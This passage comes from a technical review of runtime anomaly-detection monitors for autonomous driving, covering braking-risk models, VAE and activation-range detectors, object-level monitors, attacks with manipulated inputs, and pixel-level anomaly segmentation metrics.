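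Engineers can also treat a whole drive as one sample. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) calibrates its threshold on the highest score in each recording, and *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) calibrates on complete episodes so that its bound holds at every moment of a new episode. For the emergency brake, engineers could record 99 normal drives and set the threshold to the highest score in any of them. If the drives are exchangeable, a new normal drive would then have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, even if the frames within each drive are similar. Reducing this to 0.1% would take 999 drives.

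Such a high threshold can delay the alarm. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the detector that best ranked anomalous moments above normal ones took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score in the normal validation data. When the anomaly was a delay in the observations, that detector took 323 steps, while the fastest detector took 73 but ranked moments hardly better than chance.

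Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, predict collisions directly, since an unfamiliar input need not be dangerous. Their method widens its safety margin after each wrong prediction and narrows it after correct ones. This keeps the long-run error rate close to a target δ without any assumption about the data. After T predictions, the difference from the target is at most

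(max{δ₁, 1 − δ₁} + γ) / (Tγ),

where δ₁ is the initial setting and γ the size of the adjustments. With δ₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.13 percentage points after an hour at 20 predictions a second. After the 140 frames of one braking manoeuvre, it is 69 percentage points, which is no useful protection for that manoeuvre.

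## Sharing one small processor between an object detector and an anomaly detector

Cai and Koutsoukos timed their detectors on a desktop computer with a graphics card. A small vehicle computer may have only one graphics processor, so the anomaly detector takes processing time from the network it monitors. In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) therefore chose the settings of both networks together. They aimed to make an emergency brake safer by adding an anomaly detector, without using more computing power.

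Unlike in SMIRK, where an anomaly flag prevents braking, the car in this system brakes if the object detector finds a pedestrian or vehicle, or if the anomaly detector flags the image. A false alarm therefore causes needless braking, but a correct flag can stop the car for a pedestrian the object detector missed in heavy rain.

### Two networks taking turns

The computer is a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia board with 2 GB of memory. Its graphics processor cannot run the two networks at the same time, so each must finish before the other can start. The object detector, YOLOv7 tiny, would occupy the processor for nearly all the available time, so the anomaly detector runs first.

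In the main experiment, a new image arrives every 250 milliseconds (4 Hz), and both networks must finish before the next one. If a network misses this deadline, the system stops it and discards its work, so it cannot trigger the brake. At 50 km/h, the car travels 3.5 metres between images. If a pedestrian steps into view just after one image, the next arrives about 250 milliseconds later, and the networks can take up to 250 more to process it. The car can travel 6.9 metres in that time.

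The images come from 100 simulated city drives in CARLA, with 500 images each. Yuhas and Easwaran added artificial rain at ten levels from 0% to 90%, using ten drives per level. YOLO's performance began to fall above 10% rain, so they counted the two lowest levels as in-distribution and the other eight as OOD. They trained both networks only on in-distribution images.

They counted any pedestrian or vehicle in the image as a hazard, even a car parked at the kerb. This makes the results easy to score, but a real braking system would also have to determine whether the object is in the car's path.

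An anomaly detector can take much longer to respond when it shares a processor than when it runs alone. In *Demo Abstract*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) drove a small robot with a Jetson Nano through a model town and dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The anomaly detector took about 53 milliseconds on average when it ran alone. When it shared the main processor with object detection and lane following, its response time stayed below 800 milliseconds, and the object detector slowed down even more. Yuhas and Easwaran suspect that the memory was full, so the computer kept moving data in and out of it. The robot still stopped in time, and it raised no false alarm on a run without confetti. *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version, which stopped the robot in 87.5% of trials.

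### Adding up the risk

Yuhas and Easwaran define risk as the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by its severity, added together:

R = 3 × P(failing to brake) + 1 × P(braking needlessly).

Failing to brake has a severity of 3 because it can lead to a head-on collision. Needless braking has a severity of 1 because another car may hit this one from behind.

The probabilities refer to a single image, and five of them are enough to write out the model:

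- h: the image contains a hazard.
- c: YOLO finishes in time but overlooks a hazard.
- a: YOLO finishes in time and reports a hazard where there is none.
- e: YOLO misses its deadline. The part of e that falls on images with a hazard is eₕ.
- f: the anomaly detector finishes in time and flags the image.

For YOLO alone, the risk is

R = 3(c + e) + a.

This formula counts every missed deadline as a failure to brake, even if the road was empty.

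With the anomaly detector, the car fails to brake only if YOLO overlooks a hazard, or is late when there is one, and the anomaly detector raises no flag. The team assumes that flags are independent of YOLO's mistakes. If flags are also equally likely whether or not YOLO is late, this gives

P(failing to brake) = (c + eₕ)(1 − f).

The car brakes needlessly if YOLO reports a hazard that is not there or if the anomaly detector flags an image without a hazard. Both can happen on the same image, so the formula subtracts the overlap:

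P(braking needlessly) = a + f(1 − h) − af.

A missed deadline therefore affects the two kinds of failure in opposite ways.

| Which network is late | Failing to brake | Braking needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | More likely, unless the anomaly detector flags the image | Less likely, because a late false detection has no effect |
| Anomaly detector | More likely, if the object detector also fails | Less likely, because a late false alarm has no effect |

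In an invented example, 80% of images contain a hazard. YOLO misses a hazard in 15% of all images, reports a false one in 1%, and is late in 5% (4% with a hazard and 1% without). The risk with YOLO alone is 3 × 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.61. If the anomaly detector flags half of all images, the car fails to brake for a hazard in 9.5% of images and brakes needlessly in 10.5%, so the risk is 3 × 0.095 + 0.105 = 0.39.

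### What the search found

Every change in image size requires training a new network, so the team could not try all combinations. They used Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the designs already tested to predict which untested design is most likely to improve on them. Changing a threshold requires no new training, so they could try every threshold for each pair of networks. They accepted only designs whose average processor load was no higher than that of the best design with YOLO alone.

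| | YOLO alone, 4 Hz | Both networks, 4 Hz | Both networks, 3 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.6337 | 0.2104 | 0.2735 |
| YOLO's image, in pixels | 192 × 192 | 160 × 160 | 384 × 384 |
| YOLO's confidence threshold | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Anomaly detector's image, in pixels | None | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 |
| Time the processor is busy | 92.5% | 92.3% | 66.5% |

Yuhas and Easwaran report a risk reduction of 42.3%, but this is the absolute difference, 0.6337 − 0.2104 = 0.4233, which is not a percentage because risk on this scale can be as high as 3. The reduction relative to the original risk is 67%.

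The team found no feasible design at 5 Hz. The best 4 Hz design keeps the processor busy for an average of 231 milliseconds per image, which is longer than the 200 milliseconds between images at 5 Hz.

The best design at 3 Hz has a 30% higher risk than the best one at 4 Hz. This is odd because two networks that can finish within 250 milliseconds can also finish within 333, so the 3 Hz design should be about as good or better. Yuhas and Easwaran call the two results "on par" and conclude that the networks' accuracy is the limit when there is more time. The search may also have missed a better design, and training the same network twice gives different results. The difference of 0.06 between the two risks roughly indicates how precise these figures are.

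### Smaller images and half an autoencoder

When YOLO ran alone, it overlooked objects in very small images and missed deadlines with large ones. Both raise the risk of failing to brake, and 192 × 192 pixels was the best compromise. Running the anomaly detector within the same 250 milliseconds leaves YOLO less time, so the best size drops to 160 × 160, or 31% fewer pixels. The lower confidence threshold may partly make up for the smaller images, because YOLO then also reports objects it detects with less confidence.

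The anomaly detector can work with even less detail. Its 64 × 64 image has 8% of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image, the largest size in the search. In an earlier study, *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran, 2022), the same type of detector scored 0.83 on colour images of 224 × 224 pixels and 0.80 on grey images of 29 × 29. The score combines results for rain and brightness, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance.

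Rain can still be hard to detect in small images. With colour images of 26 × 26 pixels, that detector scored 0.82 for brightness but only 0.50 for rain. This casts some doubt on the 3 Hz design, whose detector receives 16 × 16 pixels. Each pixel covers almost 1,900 pixels of the simulated camera image, so individual raindrops are unlikely to remain visible.

The team compared two anomaly detectors, both based on a variational autoencoder. One rebuilds the image and measures the error, as in Cai and Koutsoukos's method. The other, the β-VAE detector, only encodes the image and checks whether the latent variables look normal. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) introduced the β-VAE detector in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE*.

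A β-VAE has the same training objective as an ordinary VAE, except that the penalty on unusual latent values is multiplied by a factor β. When β is somewhat above 1, the network tends to store different properties of the image, such as rain and brightness, in different latent variables, though it separates them only partly. The engineers then look at scenes with varying rain or brightness and select the latent variables that change most.

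While the car is driving, the detector measures how far each selected variable's bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, is from the standard one:

D = ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

With μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.9, D is 0.03. If rain moves μ to 2, D rises to 2.01. The detector averages D over the selected variables and converts the average into a conformal p-value.

The β-VAE detector doesn't need its decoder while the vehicle is driving. In Yuhas and Easwaran's networks, the decoder mirrors the encoder, so leaving it out saves roughly half the network's computation. The detector that rebuilds images missed its deadline so often that it had a higher risk in every experiment.

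Encoding alone is not always faster, though. On one processor core, Ramakrishna and colleagues measured 74 milliseconds for the β-VAE detector and 53 for one that rebuilds the image, although the β-VAE detector needed less memory (2.5 GB instead of 3.6). Most of its time apparently went into processing the latent variables after encoding, because it took about 400 milliseconds with all 30 variables and 74 with five. That is about 13 milliseconds per variable and 9 for everything else. Yuhas and Easwaran used only the variable that reacted best to rain, so by the same estimate their detector would take about 22 milliseconds. That would explain why the β-VAE detector was slower in Ramakrishna and colleagues' study and faster in theirs.

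Using a single variable also makes the test easier to pass, because the team chose that variable for its reaction to rain and tested the detector only on rain. An oncoming car's headlights or a dirty lens might leave the variable unchanged.

Engineers can reduce the computing time further by shrinking the network. Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, cut a β-VAE detector's computing time by 38% and lost only about 1% of its detection score. They removed layers and connections that contributed little and stored some versions with less precise numbers. But even before compression, the detector flagged 25% of normal images, along with 95.5% of unfamiliar ones. A car that took four images a second and braked at every flag would brake needlessly once a second, on average, in normal conditions.

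### Would constant braking score as well?

The risk figures depend on the share of test images with heavy rain, which the paper does not report. If all ten rain levels contributed equally, 80% of the images were OOD. If the team tested on every image not used to train or validate YOLO, about 95% were OOD, because the remaining images included 40,000 with heavier rain and only 2,000 with little or no rain. In either case, heavy rain was far more common in the test images than it is in ordinary driving.

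An invented example shows how much this matters.

| | Risk with YOLO alone | Risk with both networks |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Little or no rain | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 80% of images in heavy rain | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 5% of images in heavy rain | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The totals for the 80% mix match the published ones, but the same anomaly detector would increase the risk if heavy rain made up 5% of the images. In this example, the detector is worth having only if that share is above 13%.

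The assumption that flags are independent of YOLO's mistakes has an even larger effect. Inserting the two probabilities into the risk formula and rearranging gives

R = (1 − f) × [3(c + eₕ) + a] + f × (1 − h).

The expression in square brackets is the risk if the car relies on YOLO alone, counting a late result only when there is a hazard. The last bracket, 1 − h, is the risk if the car brakes on every image, because it then never fails to brake for a hazard but brakes needlessly whenever there is none.

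The combined risk is thus a weighted average of these two, so it cannot be lower than both. If it is 0.2104, at least one of the following must be true:

- A car that always braked would have a risk of 0.2104 or less. This is the case if at least 79% of the test images contain a pedestrian or vehicle, which is plausible in a simulated city with extra traffic.
- YOLO would have a risk of 0.2104 or less without any flags. Since its published risk is at least 0.6337, this would require it to be late on at least 14% of images that contain no hazard. Much of the improvement would then come from no longer counting those images as failures.

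This argument follows from the formulas and is not a finding of the study. The published risk would be the same if the detector had raised the same number of flags at random, so it cannot indicate whether the detector flagged the images that YOLO got wrong.

The independence assumption also makes a good anomaly detector look worse than it is. Suppose that 80% of images show heavy rain, and that YOLO overlooks a hazard in 20% of those and 2% of the others. The anomaly detector flags 95% of the images with heavy rain and 2.5% of the others. YOLO would then overlook a hazard without the anomaly detector flagging the image in 1.2% of images, but the formula gives 3.9%. Counting the test images in which either network triggered the brake would avoid this error and require no extra data.

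Needless braking is also frequent. Yuhas and Easwaran report that it accounts for most of the remaining risk, so it must occur in 10.5% to 21% of the test images. At 4 Hz, that is one image every 1.2 to 2.4 seconds on average. Drivers would not want a car that does this, but the risk figure understates the problem because needless braking has a severity of only 1.

However, the choice of severities does not explain the lower risk. If needless braking also had a severity of 3, the risk with both networks would be at most 3 × 0.2104 = 0.6312. The risk with YOLO alone would be at least 0.6337, because its own needless braking would count for more.

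The model also treats successive images as independent. Under that assumption, if the car failed to brake for 3% of images with a hazard, the chance of failing four times in a row would be less than one in a million. But neighbouring images are so similar that the real chance could be close to 3%. The risk figure does not distinguish such a run of failures from a single failure, which delays braking by only 3.5 metres at 50 km/h and may do no harm.

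Emergency braking is also a poor response to a flag in prolonged rain. A correctly working detector keeps flagging images until the rain eases, so the car would stand in the road all that time. The model has no milder option, such as slowing down. Ramakrishna and colleagues instead switched to a second controller after a flag, and they suggest one that uses radar or lidar (a laser distance sensor). Their second controller got its information directly from the simulator, so its success is weak evidence that a real one would work.

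### Rare delays and newer boards

Yuhas and Easwaran used 1,000 images, or about four minutes of driving at 4 Hz, to estimate how often the networks miss their deadlines. Even if none of the results had been late, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which is 43 late results an hour. In their best design, the processor is busy 92.3% of the time on average, so an image that takes 9% longer than average to process misses the deadline.

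Delays of that size are common on such computers. *FALCON* (2026) reports that the slowest of 100,000 runs of an image network on a newer board, the Jetson Orin NX, took 4.4 times as long as the median. The longest delay also kept growing as the measurements went on, so a short test can't establish a worst case.

The newer boards can run two networks at the same time. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) describes a way to reserve part of the graphics processor for each program. On the Jetson Orin Nano, this splits the processor into two equal halves. The programs still share the memory, so one can slow the other down by using it heavily.

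*VUDA* (2026) tested such a division on a Jetson AGX Orin, where a network that labels street scenes shared the processor with a program that drew 60 pictures a second. When the two took turns, the network missed its 33-millisecond deadline for 62% to 80% of images, depending on the settings. When the processor was divided between them, the network met the deadline for all 1,861 images, although the slowest took 31.6 milliseconds. The same kind of board can also run an accelerated detector that scores images pixel by pixel, at 75 images a second (*Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, 2026). The failure at 5 Hz is therefore specific to the Jetson Nano, but networks still compete for time on a faster board if engineers also make them larger.

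### Scoring less often

Engineers can also save time by not scoring every image. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested components of this approach with a model car on an indoor track about 20 metres long. One network predicts from a camera image whether the car will stay safely on the track. Two anomaly scores then lower the confidence in this prediction if conditions look unfamiliar.

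| Step | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Safety prediction from nine versions of one image | 14.4 ms |
| Reconstruction score for 100 images | 52.4 ms |
| Estimating the uncertainty of a motion model | 279.4 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance for 12 numbers | Less than 0.01 ms |

The time reported for the Mahalanobis distance is more than 5,000 times shorter than the time for the reconstruction score, but the two do not cover comparable work. The reconstruction time covers 100 images, at about half a millisecond each. The Mahalanobis time covers only the last step, after the computer has produced the 12 numbers. Three of those numbers describe how uncertain a second network is about the car's motion. To estimate that uncertainty, the computer runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, which takes 279.4 milliseconds.

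The reconstruction score also detected anomalies better than the Mahalanobis score. It averaged 0.83 across darkness, blur, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and delays, compared with 0.59 for the Mahalanobis score, where 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.81 for the disturbed commands, although they do not alter the camera image directly. Mao and colleagues explain that the car soon leaves its usual path, so the camera captures unfamiliar views.

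The complete calculation takes 525 milliseconds, so at ten images a second, five more images would arrive before it finished. Mao and colleagues therefore propose asynchronous scoring, in which the car makes a safety prediction for every image but updates the two anomaly scores only for every tenth. Computing both scores takes about 332 milliseconds, or an average of about 33 milliseconds per image.

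The disadvantage is that the car has to work with old scores. A new score arrives once a second and is already a third of a second old, so it is 1.3 seconds old just before the next one arrives. A full-sized car at 50 km/h would travel about 18 metres in that time. The reconstruction score is also an average over the last 100 images, or ten seconds, so a sudden change affects it only gradually.

The work averages 33 milliseconds, but it arrives in one block. If the processor cannot interrupt that block, safety predictions wait up to a third of a second, while three new images arrive. Mao and colleagues propose running the scores in a separate queue on the graphics processor, but both queues still compete for the same hardware. The car carries a Jetson Nano, but the paper does not name the computer used for the timings, so they may not apply to the car.

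For the emergency brake, asynchronous scoring would suit heavy rain, which usually lasts for minutes. The anomaly detector could check every fourth image, once a second, though the system would have to keep the latest flag in force until the next check. YOLO would then have the full 250 milliseconds for each of the other three images and could use larger versions of them. However, if mud suddenly covered the lens, the flag could arrive up to three-quarters of a second later than if every image were checked. Yuhas and Easwaran's search did not include this option because it required both networks to process every image.

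## Checking a network's internal activations against their normal ranges

An anomaly detector that runs beside an object detector competes with it for processor time. Some monitors avoid most of the extra computation by reusing numbers that the object detector already computes. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, small units that multiply their inputs by learned weights, add up the results and usually pass the sum through a simple function. The output of a neuron is its activation. Engineers run normal images through the trained network and record the usual range of each neuron's activation. In the vehicle, the monitor counts how many activations fall outside their ranges on each new image.

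### Three neurons and a vote

Suppose a network that classifies traffic signs has only three neurons in its last hidden layer. Engineers feed it training images of stop signs and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's activation. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between μ − 2σ and μ + 2σ. The network then classifies two new images, A and B, as stop signs.

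| Neuron | μ | σ | Normal range | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 (outside) |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 7.4 (outside) | 7.9 (outside) |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With a voting threshold of two neurons, the monitor accepts image A and flags image B.

A threshold of one would cause too many false alarms. If the neurons varied independently, 14% of normal stop signs (1 − 0.95³) would push at least one neuron out of its range, but only 0.7% would push out two or more. In a layer of 80 neurons, 98% of normal images would push at least one neuron out of its range, and the average number per image would be four. Real neurons tend to vary together, so the count varies more than this calculation suggests, and engineers have to use held-out images to set the threshold.

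### Gaussians against boxes

The first monitors of this kind were cruder. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) recorded only which neurons were active. *Outside the Box* (2019), by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, used the activation values themselves. For each class, it sorts the training images into clusters with similar activations and draws a box around each cluster, from the lowest to the highest value of every neuron. A new image counts as normal only if all its activation values fall inside the same box for its class.

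In 2021, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and Audi replaced the boxes with the bell-curve ranges and the vote described above (*Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*). They compared their monitor with the box monitor on four sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (F-MNIST), everyday objects such as cars and birds (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The networks learned only some of the classes, for example the digits 0 to 5, and the monitors had to flag images from the rest. In each run, the team adjusted the voting threshold until both monitors had similar false-alarm rates.

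The Gaussian monitor usually did as well as the box monitor or better, and it was clearly better on CIFAR-10. Detection rates on traffic signs were roughly 85% to 99% for both monitors. On CIFAR-10 they ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on how many classes the network had learned. The team considered the results too uneven for industrial use.

On MNIST, the team also tested which layers to monitor in a network with eight layers.

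| Monitored layers | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.6% | 8.7% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 6.4% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 79.5% | 7.5% |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 80.0% | 9.8% |

The later layers were more useful, and adding more of them helped only a little. A flag on an image from a familiar class counts as a false alarm, even if the network misclassified the image. The paper defines the false-alarm rate as the share of flags that were wrong. It also calls this rate the type 1 error, which usually means the share of normal images that were flagged, and the two can differ greatly.

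### What single ranges leave out

Hashemi and colleagues concluded that voting mattered more than accounting for how neurons vary together. Their experiment could not separate the two effects, because the box monitor accounted for joint variation but had no vote. Treating neurons as independent has the same drawback that HBOS had on the motor signals. If two neurons are both low for small stop signs and both high for large ones, the monitor still accepts a low value from one and a high value from the other.

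A follow-up from largely the same institutions, *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024), tested this directly. It divided the activations of each class into three clusters and fitted separate Gaussian ranges to each cluster. It also changed the goal from finding unfamiliar images to finding wrong predictions. Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 10% of the images that the network classified correctly. The table shows how many of the network's mistakes on familiar images each monitor flagged.

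| Monitor | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| One range per neuron and class, last hidden layer | 5.2% | 21.7% |
| The 2021 monitor, second-to-last hidden layer | 10.8% | 41.1% |
| Three clusters per class, last hidden layer | 21.7% | 49.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 24.2% | Not given |

A monitor that flagged 10% of all images at random would also catch 10% of the mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the 2021 monitor was therefore hardly better than chance, and single ranges on the last hidden layer were worse. On that same layer, the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between neurons, caught almost five times as many mistakes as the single ranges but still missed three out of four.

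The follow-up also found that the clustered monitor could save computing time by checking only the quarter of the neurons that most affected the network's output. It then caught 19.6% of the CIFAR-10 mistakes, down from 21.7%.

### RangeAD

Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, returned in March 2026 to a single range per neuron, this time without a bell curve and without separate ranges for each class. Each range runs from a low quantile of the neuron's normal activations to a high one, for example from the value that 1% of them stay below to the value that 99% stay below. The anomaly score is the number of neurons outside their ranges, added up over several layers:

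s(x) = number of neurons i with aᵢ(x) < Qᵢ(σ) or aᵢ(x) > Qᵢ(1 − σ).

Here aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, Qᵢ is its quantile on normal data, and σ is the share cut off at each end. With σ = 1%, a normal sample should push 2% of the neurons out of their ranges on average. In a network with 2,000 monitored neurons, that is 40 neurons, well below the threshold of 200 that the team used in one experiment.

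The team compared RangeAD with 18 separate detectors on 12 data sets of tabular records, and with three of those detectors on images and sounds. The accuracy score is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. The times include scoring the test data but not running the monitored network.

| Task | RangeAD's score | Best separate detector | RangeAD's added time | Fastest separate detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
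| Tabular records | At least 0.79 | 0.76 | About 2 ms | 3.7 ms |
| Optical illusions among ordinary photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 13 to 16 ms | 820 ms |
| Space images among ordinary photographs | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.68 | 12 to 13 ms | 844 ms |
| Gunshots among city sounds | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.80 | 10 to 14 ms | 71 ms |

Leaving out the network's own calculation is fair if the vehicle has to run the network anyway. The image results are less convincing as a test of accuracy. RangeAD used a large network already trained to classify photographs, while memory limits restricted two of its three competitors to training on a tenth of the available images. The autoencoder scored 0.19 on the space images, far below chance, which means it rated most of them as more normal than ordinary photographs. This may be because dark, smooth images are easy to reconstruct.

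Reusing a trained network also helps less than one would expect from RangeAD's design. On the tabular data, RangeAD beat almost all the separate detectors even before the network was trained. Training improved the result further, but much of the accuracy came from checking many random combinations of the inputs.

RangeAD needs little memory or computation. In the image test, it monitored up to 17,664 neurons, whose limits take up about 141 kilobytes at four bytes per number. Each image requires at most about 35,000 comparisons. Other monitors that read activations can require more computation. The one in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) feeds activations into a second network and takes 15 milliseconds per image, including 13 to extract features from the activations.

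None of RangeAD's test data come from vehicles. In the TUM and Audi experiments, only the traffic signs relate to driving, and classifying one sign at a time is much simpler than finding every object in a street scene.

### From single signs to street scenes

Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, applied the Gaussian ranges to PolyYolo, a variant of the YOLO object detector. Because a street image contains objects of many classes, they checked each image as a whole instead of using separate ranges for each class. They fitted the ranges to 500 Cityscapes images and used 100 others to convert the count of neurons outside their ranges into a conformal p-value. The monitor flagged images with a p-value below 5%. Each row gives the monitor's result for 100 images, using the last hidden layer.

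| Images | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes, unaltered | 3 |
| Cityscapes with weak random noise | 7 |
| Cityscapes with medium noise | 91 |
| Cityscapes with strong noise | 100 |
| KITTI | 100 |
| A2D2, Audi's own driving data | 100 |

The activation check missed almost all of the weak noise, although the paper says PolyYolo found far fewer objects with this noise present. Elsewhere, the paper calls the noise less critical because the network still found large objects.

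The perfect result on KITTI may be a weakness. Those images also show a German city, and the study does not report whether PolyYolo worked badly on them. If it worked well, all 100 flags were false alarms, and a car with a slightly different camera could lose the function altogether. A check of the whole image is also poorly suited to detecting a single strange object. The paper notes that a pedestrian may affect only a small fraction of the neurons, and the same would apply to a dog.

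*BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) checks each detected object separately. Its monitor takes 1,024 activations per object from the object detector Faster R-CNN and compares them with boxes drawn around clusters of activations. When set to accept 95% of the detections of familiar objects, it also accepted 2% to 10% of unfamiliar objects with networks trained on KITTI, and 9% to 48% with networks trained on BDD100K, a larger and more varied set of driving images. The monitor added 0.3 milliseconds to the detector's 40.8 on KITTI and 9 milliseconds to its 85.4 on BDD100K, where the class "car" alone needed 7,000 boxes.

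The results were much worse on YOLO. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, counted how often a YOLOv10 network trained on BDD100K reported a familiar class in images that contained none. The "near" images show objects that resemble the familiar classes, and the "far" images show very different objects or no recognisable object.

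| Version | False detections, near | False detections, far |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 701 | 666 |
| Original network with monitor | 363 | 371 |
| Retrained network | 133 | 85 |
| Retrained network with monitor | 80 | 47 |

The monitor in this table compares each object's activations with the nearest recorded ones. It worked better than the box monitor on this network but still accepted more than half of the original network's false detections. The box monitor accepted 75% to 78% of the false detections that remained after retraining, although these were probably the hardest cases.

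Retraining with about 2,000 images of similar-looking objects, labelled as background, worked better than the monitor and lowered accuracy on familiar objects by only about one percentage point. However, it teaches the network to ignore unfamiliar objects. This helps prevent braking for harmless shapes, but a car still has to avoid an unfamiliar animal on the road.

In both object-level studies, most of the unfamiliar objects came from general photo collections, so even these results provide little evidence about lost cargo or animals on a road. The labels were also unreliable. In one widely used test set of supposedly unfamiliar images, about 14% of the objects that the BDD100K network detected belonged to familiar classes. Correcting this lowered the measured share of accepted objects by 5.6 percentage points.

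### Shared blind spots and retraining

An activation monitor can detect only differences that reach the layer it monitors. If the earlier layers produce the same activations for a cyclist and a parked motorcycle, no range check on those activations can tell them apart. A monitor that checks only detected objects also cannot catch a pedestrian the network failed to detect.

In the 2024 follow-up's CIFAR-10 tests, the original Gaussian monitor flagged blurred images that the network misclassified less often (5%) than ordinary images that the network classified correctly (10%). Blurring removes sharp edges, which may keep activations close to their usual values.

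Retraining the network makes the ranges obsolete. A neuron that responded to wheels may now respond to something else, so engineers have to record the activations again and choose a new threshold. This takes little computing time, since PolyYolo's ranges required only 500 images, but testing the new monitor takes longer. A detector that examines the camera image independently can keep its ranges, but engineers still have to test whether it catches the new network's errors.

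Engineers may need to choose different layers. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layer or method suits which task. *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz et al., 2024) uses early layers, whereas the TUM and Audi study favoured late ones. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) combines the last fully connected layer with convolutional layers and gives a distance instead of a yes-or-no answer.

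### Inputs manipulated on purpose

People can also alter an image, or an object in front of the camera, to make a network fail. Hashemi and colleagues tested their PolyYolo monitor on images with changes calculated to mislead the network. The monitor flagged 65 of 100 images at the weakest setting, 92 at the middle one and all 100 at the strongest. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes how such changes often cause large spikes in the activations. Range checks are good at detecting spikes, which may partly explain the monitor's results.

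These figures probably overstate how well the monitor would work against a determined attacker, because the changes targeted only the object detector. Someone who knows about both can look for an image that misleads the detector while keeping enough neurons within their ranges to satisfy the voting threshold, which allows some to be outside.

Good results on natural anomalies do not carry over to attacks, because an attacker can choose inputs that the monitor misses. Rain does not change in response to the monitor, so a detection rate measured on many rainy images is a reasonable forecast for similar rain. But if a monitor catches 95% of anomalies, an attacker needs only one of the remaining 5% and can use it again on every car with the same software. Conformal guarantees do not help either, since they limit false alarms on normal data but not the number of attacks the monitor misses.

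Ferreira and colleagues expect manipulated inputs to fool general-purpose monitors and call for dedicated ones. Researchers are still developing methods to make the detectors themselves more robust, for example in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026). Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two defences. Training on manipulated images makes a network less sensitive to small, deliberate changes, while training on unfamiliar objects makes it less likely to report them. An attacker can exploit the lack of either defence, since an unaltered but unfamiliar object can also cause a confident false detection.

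## Finding unknown objects pixel by pixel on roads and railways

A monitor that gives each camera image a single score, like the activation check on PolyYolo, can easily miss a small object on the road. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) reports that obstacles cover an average of 0.12% of the pixels in Lost and Found, a set of German street images. Such an object hardly affects an average over the whole image, which is why SMIRK's autoencoder checks only the detected object.

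Anomaly segmentation instead scores every pixel or small patch, producing a map of the unfamiliar parts of an image. It builds on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns each pixel to a class such as road or car. A network trained on Cityscapes usually has 19 classes, and it has to assign a mattress on the road to one of them. The simplest anomaly score is one minus the probability of the most likely class. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) found that the methods that work best on whole images are not necessarily the best for pixels.

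### Average precision and false positives

Most studies report two measures. The first is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and AP averages it over all detection rates. Suppose two of ten pixels are anomalous and have the highest and fourth-highest scores. Precision is 1/1 when the threshold reaches the first and 2/4 when it reaches the second, so AP is 75%. Random scores would give an AP roughly equal to the share of anomalous pixels.

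FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. A Lost and Found image has about 2.1 million pixels, of which about 321,000 are normal road. An FPR95 of 1% therefore means about 3,200 falsely flagged pixels per image. These could form one region of 57 × 57 pixels or 32 regions of 10 × 10, so FPR95 alone does not give the number of false alarms.

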